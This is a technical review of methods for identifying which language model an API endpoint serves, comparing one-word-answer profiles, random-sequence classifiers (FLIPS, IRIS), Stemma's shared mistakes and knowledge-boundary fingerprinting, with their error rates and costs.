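*One Sequence Is Enough* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that two distributions can be compared directly when the set of possible answers is limited. If a model gives its most common answer 71% of the time, 30 replies estimate that share with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Thirty essays, by contrast, would usually all be different, so each text would have a count of one.

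Short answers are also cheap to collect. Bruckner gathered 326,047 replies from 165 models for $34.44, or $0.21 per model. He estimates that long texts would cost about a thousand times as much for the same number of repetitions.

A person can check the decision by reading the answers. If model A answers "gouda" 90% of the time and model B answers it 10% of the time, that answer multiplies the odds in favour of A by nine. Another independent answer with the same split raises the factor to 81. An auditor can list the answers that contributed most and ask those questions again, whereas a distance between embeddings doesn't provide such a list.

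Counting answers still requires rules for which ones are the same. Parikh reduces "A common color is blue" to "blue" and merges plurals with singulars, but counts "pine" and "pineapple" as different answers. An auditor has to apply the same rules to the reference and the endpoint, or a difference in the rules could be mistaken for a difference between models. Only 83 of the 72,192 replies in Parikh's identification study contained no usable answer.

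## One-word answers as a fingerprint

Bruckner and Parikh both identify models by counting one-word answers. Bruckner checks whether an endpoint serves the advertised model, while Parikh picks the source of a set of answers from a list of 94 models. They also score the answers differently, which matters a lot when there are few answers.

### Measuring the distance between two models

Bruckner gave 165 models ten small tasks. Eight asked for something random: a number from 1 to 100, a number from 1 to 10, a letter, a word, a colour, an animal, a city and a coin flip. The other two asked for a favourite number and a favourite colour. He gave each task in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which makes 40 combinations, or cells. Most models answered each cell 30 times at temperature 1, and the most expensive ones answered 15 times. He used a system prompt to require a single word and turned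 off reasoning in the requests.

A model's fingerprint is the set of percentages in its 40 cells. When asked in English for a random number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, while GPT-4o gave a mix of 42, 37 and 57.

Bruckner compares two models on one cell by their Jensen–Shannon divergence. With $P$ and $Q$ for the two sets of percentages and $H$ for the entropy, this is

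$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 if the models answer in the same proportions and 1 bit if they have no answer in common. Suppose one model always answers 42 and another splits evenly between 42 and 37. The average of their distributions is 75% for 42 and 25% for 37, which has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The models' own entropies are 0 and 1 bit, which average 0.5, so the divergence is 0.31 bits.

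Small samples make the divergence too large. If a model chose evenly among a hundred numbers, two sets of 15 answers would have only about two numbers in common, and the divergence between them would be about 0.87 bits even though the same model gave both. Real models choose much less evenly, which is why the divergence between two halves of one model's answers was only 0.075 bits in the median cell, compared with 0.489 bits for different models.

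The full distance between two models is the average over all their cells. Its median was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.463 between different models. The 0.140 is well above 0.075, presumably because a few cells with varied answers, such as random words, raise the average.

### Verification with few questions

Bruckner's equal error rate of 7.3% comes from 165 comparisons of a model with itself and 27,060 comparisons of one model with another, using all 40 cells. To see how few questions would do, he repeated the test with random subsets:

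| Cells | Answers needed | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first eight cells. The choice of cells also matters when there are few of them. Most subsets of four cells had an error rate between 9% and 18%. An audit with 16 cells costs between a few hundredths of a cent and a few cents, depending on the model's price.

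Part of the remaining error probably comes from using one threshold for every model. When a model's answers vary a lot, two small samples of them look far apart, so an endpoint that really serves that model can fail the test. Adding cells doesn't correct this, because small samples inflate the distance in every cell. Collecting more answers per cell would help, and a separate threshold for each model might too.

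The 7.3% was also measured under easy conditions. Bruckner split the answers into odd- and even-numbered halves, so both halves cover the same period and about the same mix of providers. In practice, an auditor compares an endpoint with a reference from a different source.

For 31 of the models, OpenRouter had sent enough requests to different providers to compare them. The median distance between two providers of the same model was 0.227, compared with 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers. When the reference came from a different provider, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880, which means a substitute was closer to the reference than the genuine model was in 12% of comparisons, up from 3%. The true drop may be smaller, since some of these providers may not have been serving the genuine model. But a customer who collects the reference from one company and tests another should expect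 an AUC closer to 0.880.

### Assigning a model to a family

To reach his 59.5% accuracy at sorting models into families, Bruckner gave each model the family of its nearest neighbour, leaving out the model itself. This worked well for some families and poorly for others:

| Family | Models | Share of the family found | Share of assignments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 21 | 90% | 70% |
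| GLM | 12 | 83% | 100% |
| Mistral | 16 | 81% | 87% |
| Qwen | 30 | 73% | 50% |
| Claude | 12 | 58% | 54% |
| Llama | 12 | 58% | 88% |
| Gemini | 11 | 55% | 43% |

The 59.5% accuracy includes a group of 17 models from unrelated companies, which Bruckner labelled "other" and treated as a family. Only one of the 17 was classified as "other". For the genuine families alone, accuracy is about 66%.

Later training can hide a model's origin. Nvidia built Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B from a Llama model, but its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama. Parikh's census used a different measure and different questions, and found a similar rate: a model's nearest neighbour was a relative 60% of the time. One-word answers therefore provide some evidence of descent, but not enough to settle a dispute about a single model.

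### Parikh's likelihood score

Parikh calculates how likely each candidate would be to give the new answers and picks the one most likely to give them, rather than measuring a distance.

He asked 94 models 96 questions, such as "Name a smell" and "Name a poet", eight times each. The requests went through OpenRouter at temperature 1, with no system prompt and with each model's default reasoning setting. The score of model $m$ for a set of new answers is

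$$S(m) = \sum_{(c,a)} \ln\frac{n_m(c,a)+0.1}{N_m(c)+0.1\,V_c}$$

Here $n_m(c,a)$ is how many times the model gave answer $a$ to question $c$ when Parikh built its profile, and $N_m(c)$ is the number of stored answers to that question. $V_c$ is the number of different answers to the question across all the models, plus one. Summing over all the new answers treats them as independent.

Suppose each profile holds eight answers to "Name a smell" and $V$ is 10. Model A answered "petrichor" six times and model B never did. If the endpoint answers "petrichor", the probability of that answer is (6 + 0.1)/(8 + 1) = 0.678 under A and (0 + 0.1)/(8 + 1) = 0.011 under B. The answer is 61 times as likely under A as under B, so its log-probability is ln 61 = 4.1 nats higher under A. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms.

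An answer that both models usually give barely changes the score. If A answered "oak" eight times out of eight and B seven times, another "oak" favours A by a factor of only 8.1/7.1, or 1.14. Nobody therefore has to mark the useful answers in advance.

The 0.1, called a pseudocount, is added because eight answers are too few to prove that a model never gives a particular word. Without it, B's probability of answering "petrichor" would be 0, and a single "petrichor" would rule B out whatever the other answers were. A larger pseudocount reduces the weight of that answer. With 1 in place of 0.1, the same answer would favour A by a factor of only 7.

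The exact pseudocount hardly matters as long as it is small. When Parikh tried several values on 66 of the questions, forty answers identified the right model 92.0% of the time with a pseudocount of 0.1, 91.9% with 0.01 and 87.0% with 1.

### Accuracy by number of answers

To test the score, Parikh hid two of each model's eight answers to every question and built the profiles from the other six. He did this four times, hiding a different pair each time.

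| Questions | Exact model, one answer each | Exact model, two answers each | Family, one answer each | Family, two answers each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% | 39.9% | 53.0% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% | 63.6% | 76.2% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% | 84.9% | 94.1% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 99.1% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |

These results are for randomly chosen questions, and choosing the questions well raises accuracy when there are few of them. Accuracy depends most on the total number of answers. With forty answers, the model is identified correctly 92.5% of the time if they come from forty questions and 90.7% if they come from twenty questions asked twice, so a new question helps slightly more than a repeat.

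More answers also change the kind of error. With five answers, more than four-fifths of the wrong identifications name a model from another family, while with 96, all of them name a different model from the correct family. An investigator with many answers can therefore be much surer of the family than of the version.

The family figures are far higher than Bruckner's 59.5%, but the two tests differ. Parikh's list includes the model that gave the answers, so identifying that model also gives the right family. Bruckner removed it from the list, so his method could only get the family right by matching the answers to a related model.

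Larger profiles might reduce the number of new answers needed. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, stored 1,000 answers per model to each of five questions with a fixed set of options. They also chose the model that made the new answers most probable. In simulations with 15 candidates, this identified the right model 63% of the time with five answers, 98% with 25 and 99.9% with 50. The task was easier than Parikh's because there were fewer candidates. The simulations also drew the "new" answers from the stored ones, so they leave out any change between the day of the reference and the day of the test.

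### Three ways to score the same answers

Parikh compared the likelihood score with two simpler rules on the same 66 questions. One picks the model whose answers have the smallest Jensen–Shannon divergence from the new answers. The other counts how many of the new answers match each model's most common answer.

| Questions × answers to each | Likelihood | Jensen–Shannon | Favourite answers |
|---|---|---|---|
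| 10 × 1 | 50.1% | 32.8% | 31.8% |
| 20 × 1 | 77.1% | 51.8% | 55.4% |
| 40 × 1 | 92.0% | 64.8% | 75.8% |
| 10 × 2 | 64.9% | 49.9% | 39.3% |
| 20 × 2 | 89.3% | 71.8% | 67.6% |
| 40 × 2 | 96.9% | 84.6% | 85.3% |

The favourite-answer rule does worse because it uses only each model's most common answer. It can't distinguish a model that answered "lavender" five times and "petrichor" three times from one that answered "lavender" eight times.

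A single answer shows the weakness of the Jensen–Shannon rule. If the endpoint has answered a question once, its divergence from a model's profile depends only on how often that model gave the same answer. The divergence is 1 if the model never gave that answer, 0.72 if it did so once in eight tries, and 0 if it always did. Going from never to once in eight tries therefore lowers the divergence by 0.28, less than half the 0.72 drop from once in eight tries to always.

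The likelihood score reverses this by giving more weight to whether a model produces a word at all than to how often it does. With the same eight stored answers, a word that appears once gets 11 times the probability of a word that never appears, and a word that appears all eight times gets 7.4 times the probability of a word that appears once. Two models with the same most common answer often differ in whether they produce some other word at all.

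This comparison doesn't show that Bruckner's method is poor, because Parikh had only one or two new answers per question, while Bruckner collected 15 or more per cell from most models. The Jensen–Shannon rule gained about 20 points when forty questions had two answers each instead of one, and it might narrow the gap further with fifteen. But an auditor who can collect only forty answers should use the likelihood.

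### A blinded test on a second host

The answers Parikh hid came from the same collection as the profiles, which could make identification look easier than it is. He therefore queried ten open-weight models through another company, DeepInfra, and gave each model a random code name. He recorded his method's guesses before anyone looked up which model each code name referred to.

With two answers to nearly all 96 questions, the method identified all ten models, which is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 69% to 100%. With the best twenty questions, it identified eight. In one of the two misses, the right model came second by 0.3 nats, so the evidence favoured the wrong model by a factor of only 1.35. In the other, the right model came third, 5.9 nats behind the first, so the evidence strongly favoured a wrong model, by a factor of about 365.

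The second host, DeepInfra, is one of the providers to which the first, OpenRouter, sends requests. Parikh did not record which providers had supplied the profiles, so some of the reference answers may have come from DeepInfra itself.

The ten-out-of-ten result is compatible with the drop in Bruckner's AUC between providers because the tasks differ. A change of provider can push an endpoint's answers past a fixed verification threshold and still leave them closer to the right model than to any other. For example, an endpoint at a distance of 0.25 from its own model and 0.40 from the next closest would fail a threshold of 0.20 but still be identified correctly.

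### The effect of a system prompt

Bruckner describes the fingerprint as stable across providers, temperatures and time. Parikh also tested whether it holds when conditions change. He asked 14 models 31 of the questions in three ways and identified the models using the original profiles, which were collected without a system prompt.

| System prompt | 10 questions × 2 | 20 × 2 | 31 × 2 | 31 × 4 |
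|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, on a later day | 66% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 60% | 82% | 89% | 94% |
| "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." | 56% | 74% | 86% | 91% |

The first prompt caused a drop of 6 to 9 points and the second a drop of 9 to 16. Asking more questions recovers much of the loss, so these prompts weaken the fingerprint but do not remove it.

Both system prompts are mild, and neither tells the model how to choose. A shop's chatbot might have a page of instructions about tone and products, which could change its answers more. Chen and colleagues found that system prompts had little effect on answers to MMLU, but most of those questions have one right answer. System prompts may have more effect on an open-ended request like "Name a smell".

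Miao and colleagues tested more changes against a stricter standard, which was whether the answers still matched the reference statistically. They kept the model the same, changed the instructions or sampling settings, and ran 100 audits for each change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of its audits after minor changes such as a neutral system prompt. GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash often failed after some minor changes. DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of its audits when the only change was a request for lowercase answers.

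Miao and colleagues show that under these changes, the percentages behind a fingerprint can shift a lot while the model stays the same. They did not try to name the models, and a failed match is not the same as a wrong identification. An auditor can reduce the problem by sending their own system prompt, as Bruckner does, and collecting the reference under the same prompt. According to Parikh, the caller's prompt replaces the provider's default on many services, though on others the provider's text stays in place.

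How a model is run can matter even more than the prompt. For the census, Parikh ran Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on local hardware with 8-bit weights and compared it with the same model behind an API. Their most common answers matched in only 58 of 96 categories. He didn't isolate the cause, which could be the 8-bit rounding, the reasoning setting or the way the software formats the conversation. Someone who downloads an open model to build a reference could therefore get a profile that poorly matches endpoints that do serve the model they claim to.

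### Stability over time

When Parikh repeated the questions on 1 October 2026 without a system prompt, the 14 models' favourite answers matched their earlier ones 89% of the time. When a single day's answers were split in half, the favourites in the two halves matched 84% of the time. Each half contained fewer answers, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign that the favourites had changed.

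Parikh's list of collection dates shows that only two of the 14 models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, had any earlier answers from July. Six had none from before 25 September, less than a week before the repeat. The evidence therefore covers less time than Parikh suggests when he describes the earlier answers as weeks to three months old.

Matching favourites is also a coarse test, as he acknowledges. If a model's share of "lavender" answers fell from 90% to 55%, "lavender" would still be its favourite, but the likelihood of a typical set of answers would change considerably. The 98% identification rate on the later day is better evidence because it uses all the answers, but for most of the models it covers the same short interval.

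For a longer comparison, Parikh pooled the census answers of 41 models from July, and separately those from September and October. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two pools was 0.031 bits per question, barely more than the 0.028 between two random halves of the same answers. The most common answer changed for only two of 31 questions. But pooling can hide changes in individual models. If one model switches from "diamond" to "sapphire" and another does the reverse, the pool stays the same even though both models' profiles are out of date.

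A company can also put a new checkpoint behind an old name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who queried ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. The reversal doesn't show whether the model's one-word answers changed, but it is a reason to distrust an old profile. Bruckner advises collecting the reference again after model updates, but did not test how far fingerprints drift over several months. Customers often won't know about an update, so collecting a fresh reference for every audit is safer.

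### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning changes what the counts measure. Without it, a one-word answer comes almost directly from the model's probabilities for the next token. With it, the model first writes a reasoning text $r$, which is itself random, and the probability of answer $a$ becomes an average over all the texts it might have written:

$$P(a) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(a \mid r)$$

Investigators can also build a profile from the one-word answers a model gives after reasoning, but it differs from the profile of its immediate answers. Suppose a model asked to name a smell answers "petrichor" 80% of the time when it replies immediately. If it reasons first, and usually lists several smells and picks the best known, its most common answer may become "lavender", even though its weights are the same.

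Bruckner avoided the problem by leaving out every model whose reasoning he could not turn off, such as OpenAI's o-series. Some providers ignored the setting that turns reasoning off, so he discarded the 2,486 answers (0.76% of the total) that included reasoning. He also excluded some leading chat models that showed no reasoning but used 40 to 60 tokens for each one-word answer, because he could not rule out hidden reasoning. His error rates therefore don't cover models that always reason.

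Parikh kept such models and used their default settings, which can lead to a different mistake. When he turned reasoning off for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, his method identified it as the older Kimi K2, which doesn't reason. This happened at all three providers that returned one-word answers and otherwise passed as K2.5, and K2.5 ranked second each time. An auditor who saw only that result could accuse an honest provider of serving an old version. Storing two profiles for each such model, one with reasoning and one without, should prevent some of these errors. But if K2.5 without reasoning answers like K2, the questions can't distinguish them.

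### Conditions that nobody has tested

Parikh's method always names one of the models on its list, and he did not test whether it could reject them all. An answer that no profiled model ever gave is the clearest sign of an unknown model, but it lowers the score of every candidate with a full profile by the same amount, so the ranking does not change. A minimum score, or a minimum lead over the runner-up, might catch such cases, but it would also reject some correct identifications. Bruckner's threshold can reject a claimed model, but he reports no results for naming the exact model behind an endpoint.

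Parikh collected all answers at temperature 1, and Bruckner's verification results also come from temperature 1. A lower temperature makes a model's occasional answers rarer, and the likelihood score relies on those answers. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, tested their free-text method at 36 combinations of temperature and top-p. Many services fix the temperature, so an auditor's reference and test answers will share the same temperature if both come from the same service. This doesn't help when comparing providers of an open-weight model, because each provider can choose its own settings.

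Bruckner argues that an auditor can phrase the questions in endless ways, so a dishonest provider can't recognise them and send them to the genuine model. He left testing this for later work. The census suggests that rewording could fail, since "a precious stone" and "a gemstone" got very different answers. Each new wording might then need its own reference answers. A safer way to vary an audit is to draw from a large set of questions with stored profiles. In Parikh's tests, random sets of forty questions identified the right model between 89% and 94% of the time.

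It is also unclear how one-word answers compare with other methods on the same models. Parikh did not run FLIPS or any other random-sequence method on his 94 models. Meng and colleagues cite Bruckner's work, but they apply every method they compare to their own sequences of integers. LLMmap's 95.3% among 42 models and Parikh's 92.5% among 94 come from different models, years and amounts of text, so they can't show which method is better. A fair test would give each method the same models, budget and hidden system prompts.

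## Random sequences, forced choices and knowledge limits

The simplest structured probe calls for a one-word answer. Others call for a string of random digits, a choice among fixed options, or a fact at the limit of the model's knowledge. Changing the settings affects these probes very differently, so a probe that suits one task can fail at another.

### Why requested randomness is biased

Bruckner notes that models asked for a random number produce certain numbers more often than others. Their longer random strings are biased too. To produce fair random bits, a model would have to give both symbols a probability near 50% at every step and leave the choice to the sampling software. Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPS*, tested whether models do this by asking for random sequences of two given tokens, such as "car" and "sun", and comparing the two probabilities at each position.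 For most pairs of tokens, the probabilities were within a factor of two of each other less than a quarter of the time.

Richardeau and colleagues conclude that the model has usually settled the choice before sampling. This slightly overstates the case, because their measure counts a token with a probability of 70% as settled, even though sampling picks a different token 30% of the time. But a persistent bias is enough for a fingerprint. A fair coin switches symbols 50% of the time. If a model switches 60% of the time, its rate is only two standard deviations from the coin's after 100 steps, but 11 after 32 sequences of that length.

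The biases differ between models, probably because there is no rule for imitating randomness, so each model ends up with its own arbitrary pattern. Sequences that look more random aren't necessarily harder to trace to their source. Sequences of 0s and 1s passed 74% of standard randomness tests on average, and sequences of other token pairs passed 46%, but both kinds were about equally useful for identifying the model.

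### FLIPS and the value of sensitivity

FLIPS treats one model under two system prompts, or at two levels of precision, as two "instances". It describes each random sequence with 57 statistics, 31 of which come from a test suite that the US standards institute NIST published for cryptographic random-number generators. A gradient-boosting classifier uses the statistics to pick the underlying model, and a second classifier then picks one of that model's instances.

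Richardeau and colleagues built 237 instances from 25 open-weight models by varying the temperature, system prompt and precision. They also included five "abliterated" copies, whose weights had been edited to disable refusals. With 32 sequences, FLIPS identified the exact instance 77% of the time, compared with 0.4% for random guessing. LLMmap, retrained on the same instances, reached at most 33% using up to eight queries, while FLIPS reached 60% with eight.

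This sensitivity helps a regulator who has approved a model in one configuration and wants to know whether a company still runs it that way. LLMmap generally identified an abliterated copy as the original, which is correct about its origin but would hide the loss of its safety training. The sensitivity is a problem for a customer who wants to know whose weights an endpoint runs, because a new system prompt could look like a new model.

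FLIPS partly avoids this fault because most of its errors concern the settings. It got the system prompt wrong 25% as often as random guessing would, the precision 19% as often, the temperature 5% as often and the underlying model only 1% as often. A customer could therefore ignore the configuration in its answer and use only the model's name. However, the exact configuration was on the list in these tests, and a reseller's hidden prompt usually won't be.

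Unlisted instances are much harder to recognise. When Richardeau and colleagues left out 10% of the instances, FLIPS flagged 41% of these as unknown, and only 23% of its flags were correct. Its overall accuracy in this open setting was 66%. Parikh reports higher figures for FLIPS, 96% and 90%, which presumably come from an earlier version of the paper.

### IRIS: how many questions to ask

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, also use requested randomness, but their method, IRIS, looks for a change of model. It asks for short strings, such as eight digits or sixteen bits, and describes each reply with 179 numbers. These cover its format, how often each symbol occurs and which symbols follow which. A classifier then estimates the probability that the claimed model wrote the reply. With $y_i$ for the $i$-th of $m$ replies, the endpoint's score is

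$$S_m = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln P(\text{claimed model} \mid y_i)$$

The auditor rejects the endpoint if the score is above a threshold that the genuine model's score rarely exceeds. IRIS can also identify the source model. Among 17 models on OpenRouter, it was right 68% of the time from one eight-digit string and 98% of the time from 32 strings.

The error falls roughly exponentially with the number of queries, so an auditor can estimate in advance how many queries an audit needs. If trial queries to known models show an error (measured as 1 minus the AUC) of 0.20 with one query, 0.10 with two and 0.05 with three, each additional query halves the error, and six queries should bring it below 0.01. On 30 pairings of six Qwen3 models, planning this way met the target for 87% of the pairs, while giving every pair the same number of queries met it for 73%. Both methods used about nine queries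 per pair on average.

IRIS can also detect a reseller who substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests. It counts "tells", replies that are unusual for the claimed model. If the substitute handles a share $\varepsilon$ of the requests and a share $q$ of its replies are tells, the probability of seeing at least one tell in $m$ requests is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon q)^m$$

If a tenth of requests go to a substitute model and half of the substitute's replies are tells, an auditor who sends 59 requests has a 95% chance of seeing at least one tell. But a single tell is good evidence of substitution only if the genuine model almost never produces any. If 1% of the genuine model's replies were tells, an endpoint that never substitutes would still produce at least one in 59 requests 45% of the time. The auditor then has to compare the rates of tells, and halving the substituted share can quadruple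 the number of requests needed.

Zhang and colleagues simulated such resellers by mixing real replies from pairs of models. When 30% of the requests were substituted, they detected the substitution 85% of the time using 80 queries, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. These rates are for 218 of the 272 pairs. The other 54 pairs were too similar to separate reliably. Many were closely related models, which a dishonest reseller might well choose.

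IRIS is meant to ignore temperature. In one test, it estimated the substituted share at 0.04 when only the temperature had changed and at 0.53 when the model had changed. FLIPS recognises temperatures well from the same kind of data because its training set labels each temperature separately, while the IRIS training set labels only the models. The training labels therefore largely determine whether a method treats a setting as part of the identity. IRIS is still sensitive to how a model is run. It distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open-weight model, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to differences in precision and software.

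### One long sequence of integers

Meng and colleagues get many observations from a single request. They ask a model to choose 294 integers between 1 and 355 by "first instinct", without tools, counting or repeated patterns. They collected 5,036 such answers from 51 models, using prompts in Chinese, Japanese and English.

The classifier has two parts. One uses 944 statistics, such as how often each number and final digit occurs and the size of the jumps between neighbouring numbers. The other is a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, which processes the numbers in order. Together they identified the model that produced a single answer 92.7% of the time. Always naming the most common model in the test set would be right about 13% of the time.

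The statistics alone reached 91.3% accuracy, and the order of the numbers adds fairly little. The number of integers matters much more. Accuracy fell to 50% when Meng and colleagues used only the first 32. Zhang and colleagues found no stable relationship between accuracy and the requested length of a string. The two results are compatible because reading more of the same reply adds evidence, while requesting a longer string produces a different reply.

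With one answer, 37 of the 55 errors were between models from the same company. Accuracy rose to 96.1% with two answers and 97.1% with four. All the errors that remained with four answers were between models from the same company.

Meng and colleagues did not separately control the system prompts, sampling settings, reasoning modes or earlier conversation. If most of one model's answers came through one interface, the classifier may have learned to recognise that interface as well as the model. The test answers came from the same collection, so the test did not measure how much accuracy would drop on an unfamiliar endpoint. The test was also closed-set, meaning that every answer came from a model the classifier had been trained to recognise.

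### Shared mistakes as evidence of descent

Answers to multiple-choice questions can be counted, but most of these questions are little help in identifying a model's origin, because capable models tend to answer them correctly. In *Stemma*, Zhang and colleagues therefore look for questions on which the source model makes a stable and unusual mistake.

They start with 3,000 questions from MMLU and ask each one four times, rotating the options so that each appears once under every letter. This separates a preference for an answer from a preference for the letter B. A question has to pass four tests:

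- The source model chooses the same answer in nearly every rotation.
- It prefers that answer to the runner-up by a wide margin in log-probability, so that small changes to the model are unlikely to reverse the choice.
- The answer is wrong.
- An unrelated model rarely chooses it.

The 40 best questions form the fingerprint. The investigator asks the suspect model all four rotations of each question, and the score is the fraction of the 160 replies that match the source model's answers. A reply without a usable answer counts as a mismatch. The suspect only has to return text, but choosing the questions requires the source model's logits, so only that model's developer can use the method unless the weights are open.

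Stemma traces modified descendants of a model well. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related through fine-tuning, merging, quantization or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The AUC was 0.967. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs as related, it identified 88% of the related ones. It also worked well across different system prompts, role-play, retrieved documents and sampling settings, with an AUC of 0.995 in a separate test.

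The four rival methods did much worse, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.67, but much of the gap arose because base models received plain text while many of the suspects received the same questions in a chat template. When every model received plain text, a rival called Model Provenance Testing, which compares next tokens, had a higher AUC than Stemma (0.988 against 0.965). Stemma still found more descendants at the 1% threshold (90% against at most 82%).

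This robustness has the opposite drawback to FLIPS's sensitivity, because a match points to a shared origin but doesn't show whether the endpoint serves the original or a modified copy. AdaptPrint has the same drawback. A provider could also train a stolen model to change its answers to MMLU, which is public. Private questions would make this harder.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

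Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting (KBF) also uses stable mistakes, but it builds its questions from obscure numerical facts and doesn't require logits. For example, when asked for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, GPT-5.4 consistently gives 126 °C. The answer doesn't have to be correct, as long as the genuine model repeats it and other models don't.

Fang and colleagues compared three kinds of question on four models: common facts, very obscure facts, and facts near the boundary of what a model knows. On common facts, other models gave the reference model's answer 78% to 96% of the time. On very obscure facts, the reference model matched its own earlier answers only 39% to 45% of the time. On facts near the boundary, it matched its own earlier answers 84% to 93% of the time, and other models matched it 44% to 79% of the time.

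To find these questions, KBF has the reference model propose facts in 15 fields, such as drug half-lives and the release years of programming languages. It usually drops those that a small model answers the same way. It then asks about the rest again with different prompts and at a higher temperature, and keeps the ones with consistent answers. Each field has its own tolerance, for example 3 °C for a boiling point and 10% for a half-life.

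The decision rule allows for the reference model's own inconsistency. Suppose it contradicts its stored answers on 3 of 200 questions, or 1.5%. Its true rate could be higher, so KBF takes the 99% upper confidence limit, here $p_0$ = 4.9%. If the suspect gives $k$ mismatches in $n$ valid answers, KBF rejects it when

$$P(X \ge k) < 0.05, \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(n, p_0)$$

In this example, 15 mismatches would pass and 16 would fail. The rule assumes that the questions are independent, but KBF sends them in groups of ten, so a problem with one request could affect several answers.

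Fang and colleagues tested KBF on 16 commercial endpoints. It detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper or in the same price tier, and it falsely rejected none of the 16 genuine models. A later test with 28 endpoints also produced no false alarms. Zero false alarms across 44 endpoints is still compatible with an actual rate of up to about 7%.

They then compared the methods on five models under six combinations of role prompt, temperature and retrieved documents:

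| Method | Genuine models wrongly rejected | Substitutes detected |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| IRIS | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |
| LLMmap | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| ZeroPrint | 23 of 30 | 45 of 60 |
| Model Equality Testing | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

KBF's developers ran the comparison, and the other methods might do better with references collected under matching settings. But the result supports the idea that a role prompt changes a model's style and random choices more than its recall of boiling points.

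KBF is less reliable when the substitute has more knowledge than the claimed model. It missed 13 of 85 substitutions by a more expensive model, and GPT-4.1 nano was the claimed model in ten of those. A stronger model can correctly answer many questions at the edge of a weaker model's knowledge, so their answers often match. A reseller has little reason to substitute a more expensive model, but a researcher who wants to know exactly which model produced a result would still want to detect the switch.

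Partial substitution is also harder to detect. In simulations with two rounds of questions, a cheap substitute had to handle between 15% and 34% of the requests, depending on the pair of models, before KBF detected it 95% of the time. For substitutes of the same class, the range was 22% to 55%.

An audit of Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.24 and one of GPT-6 Astra cost $0.67, not counting the cost of finding the questions. An auditor can also disguise the questions by changing their format. With each of four other formats, including ordinary questions sent one at a time, the audit detected all ten substitutes tested and raised no false alarms on five genuine models.

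### A fixed format does not make answers stable

Stemma and KBF get stable answers by discarding unstable questions. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave models personality questionnaires without that step. They had the models rate statements from 1 to 5, shuffled the statements into 250 orders, mostly used temperature zero, and collected over two million responses. The abstract counts 25 models, but the methods section lists 29.

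The ratings changed with the order. Even for models with more than 400 billion parameters, the standard deviation of the answers to one statement was above 0.3. Rewording the statements increased the variation in large models. Reasoning before answering also increased it in most cases, apparently because a model's justifications differed between runs.

A model's usual answer can still be clear when the standard deviation is 0.3. For example, a model that answers 4 in 90% of the orders and 3 in the other 10% has exactly that standard deviation. How useful the usual answer is for identification depends on how other models answer. Tosato and colleagues were measuring how consistent the answers were, not whether they identify a model.

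The order matters because each model could see its earlier answers in the same conversation. An auditor can remove this effect by starting a new conversation for every question. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports a related problem with random-number probes. When the reference came from fresh conversations but the models answered after a long one, the probes wrongly flagged five of nine genuine models between 24% and 100% of the time. Using a reference with a matching conversation history avoided these false alarms.

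*Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (Münker, 2025) tries to identify a model by how its answers relate to each other instead of by the answers themselves. Six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families each filled in a 32-statement questionnaire about humour 1,000 times. A model's fingerprint is the set of correlations between its ratings for all 496 pairs of statements. For example, one correlation measures whether the model agrees more with another statement in runs where it agrees more with "I enjoy making people laugh". Münker compares two fingerprints by their cosine similarity.

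The fingerprints did not group the models by family. Similarities between models ranged from −0.05 to 0.09, and some of the highest were between different families. Two unrelated lists of 496 random numbers would have a similarity within about 0.09 of zero 95% of the time, so these results look much like noise. The average similarity between groups of 100 people was 0.82. Comparing two separate batches of 1,000 runs from the same model would test whether its fingerprint is consistent, which is necessary for identifying it.

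Correlations also leave out the evidence that is most useful to Stemma. If a model gives a statement the same rating every time, that rating doesn't correlate with anything, even if the rating is unusual. The average rating for each statement might identify models better.

### Choosing a probe for the task

| Task | Suitable probe | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Check a claimed model under unknown settings | Facts at the edge of its knowledge (KBF) | Trusted access to the claimed model |
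| Name one of many known models | Random digits or integers, or one-word answers | Labelled replies from every candidate |
| Trace a modified descendant | Selected multiple-choice questions (Stemma) | The source model's logits |
| Check that a model still runs as approved | Random sequences labelled by configuration (FLIPS) | References for each configuration |
| Estimate the share of substituted requests | Random strings (IRIS) or boundary facts (KBF) | Replies from the likely substitutes |

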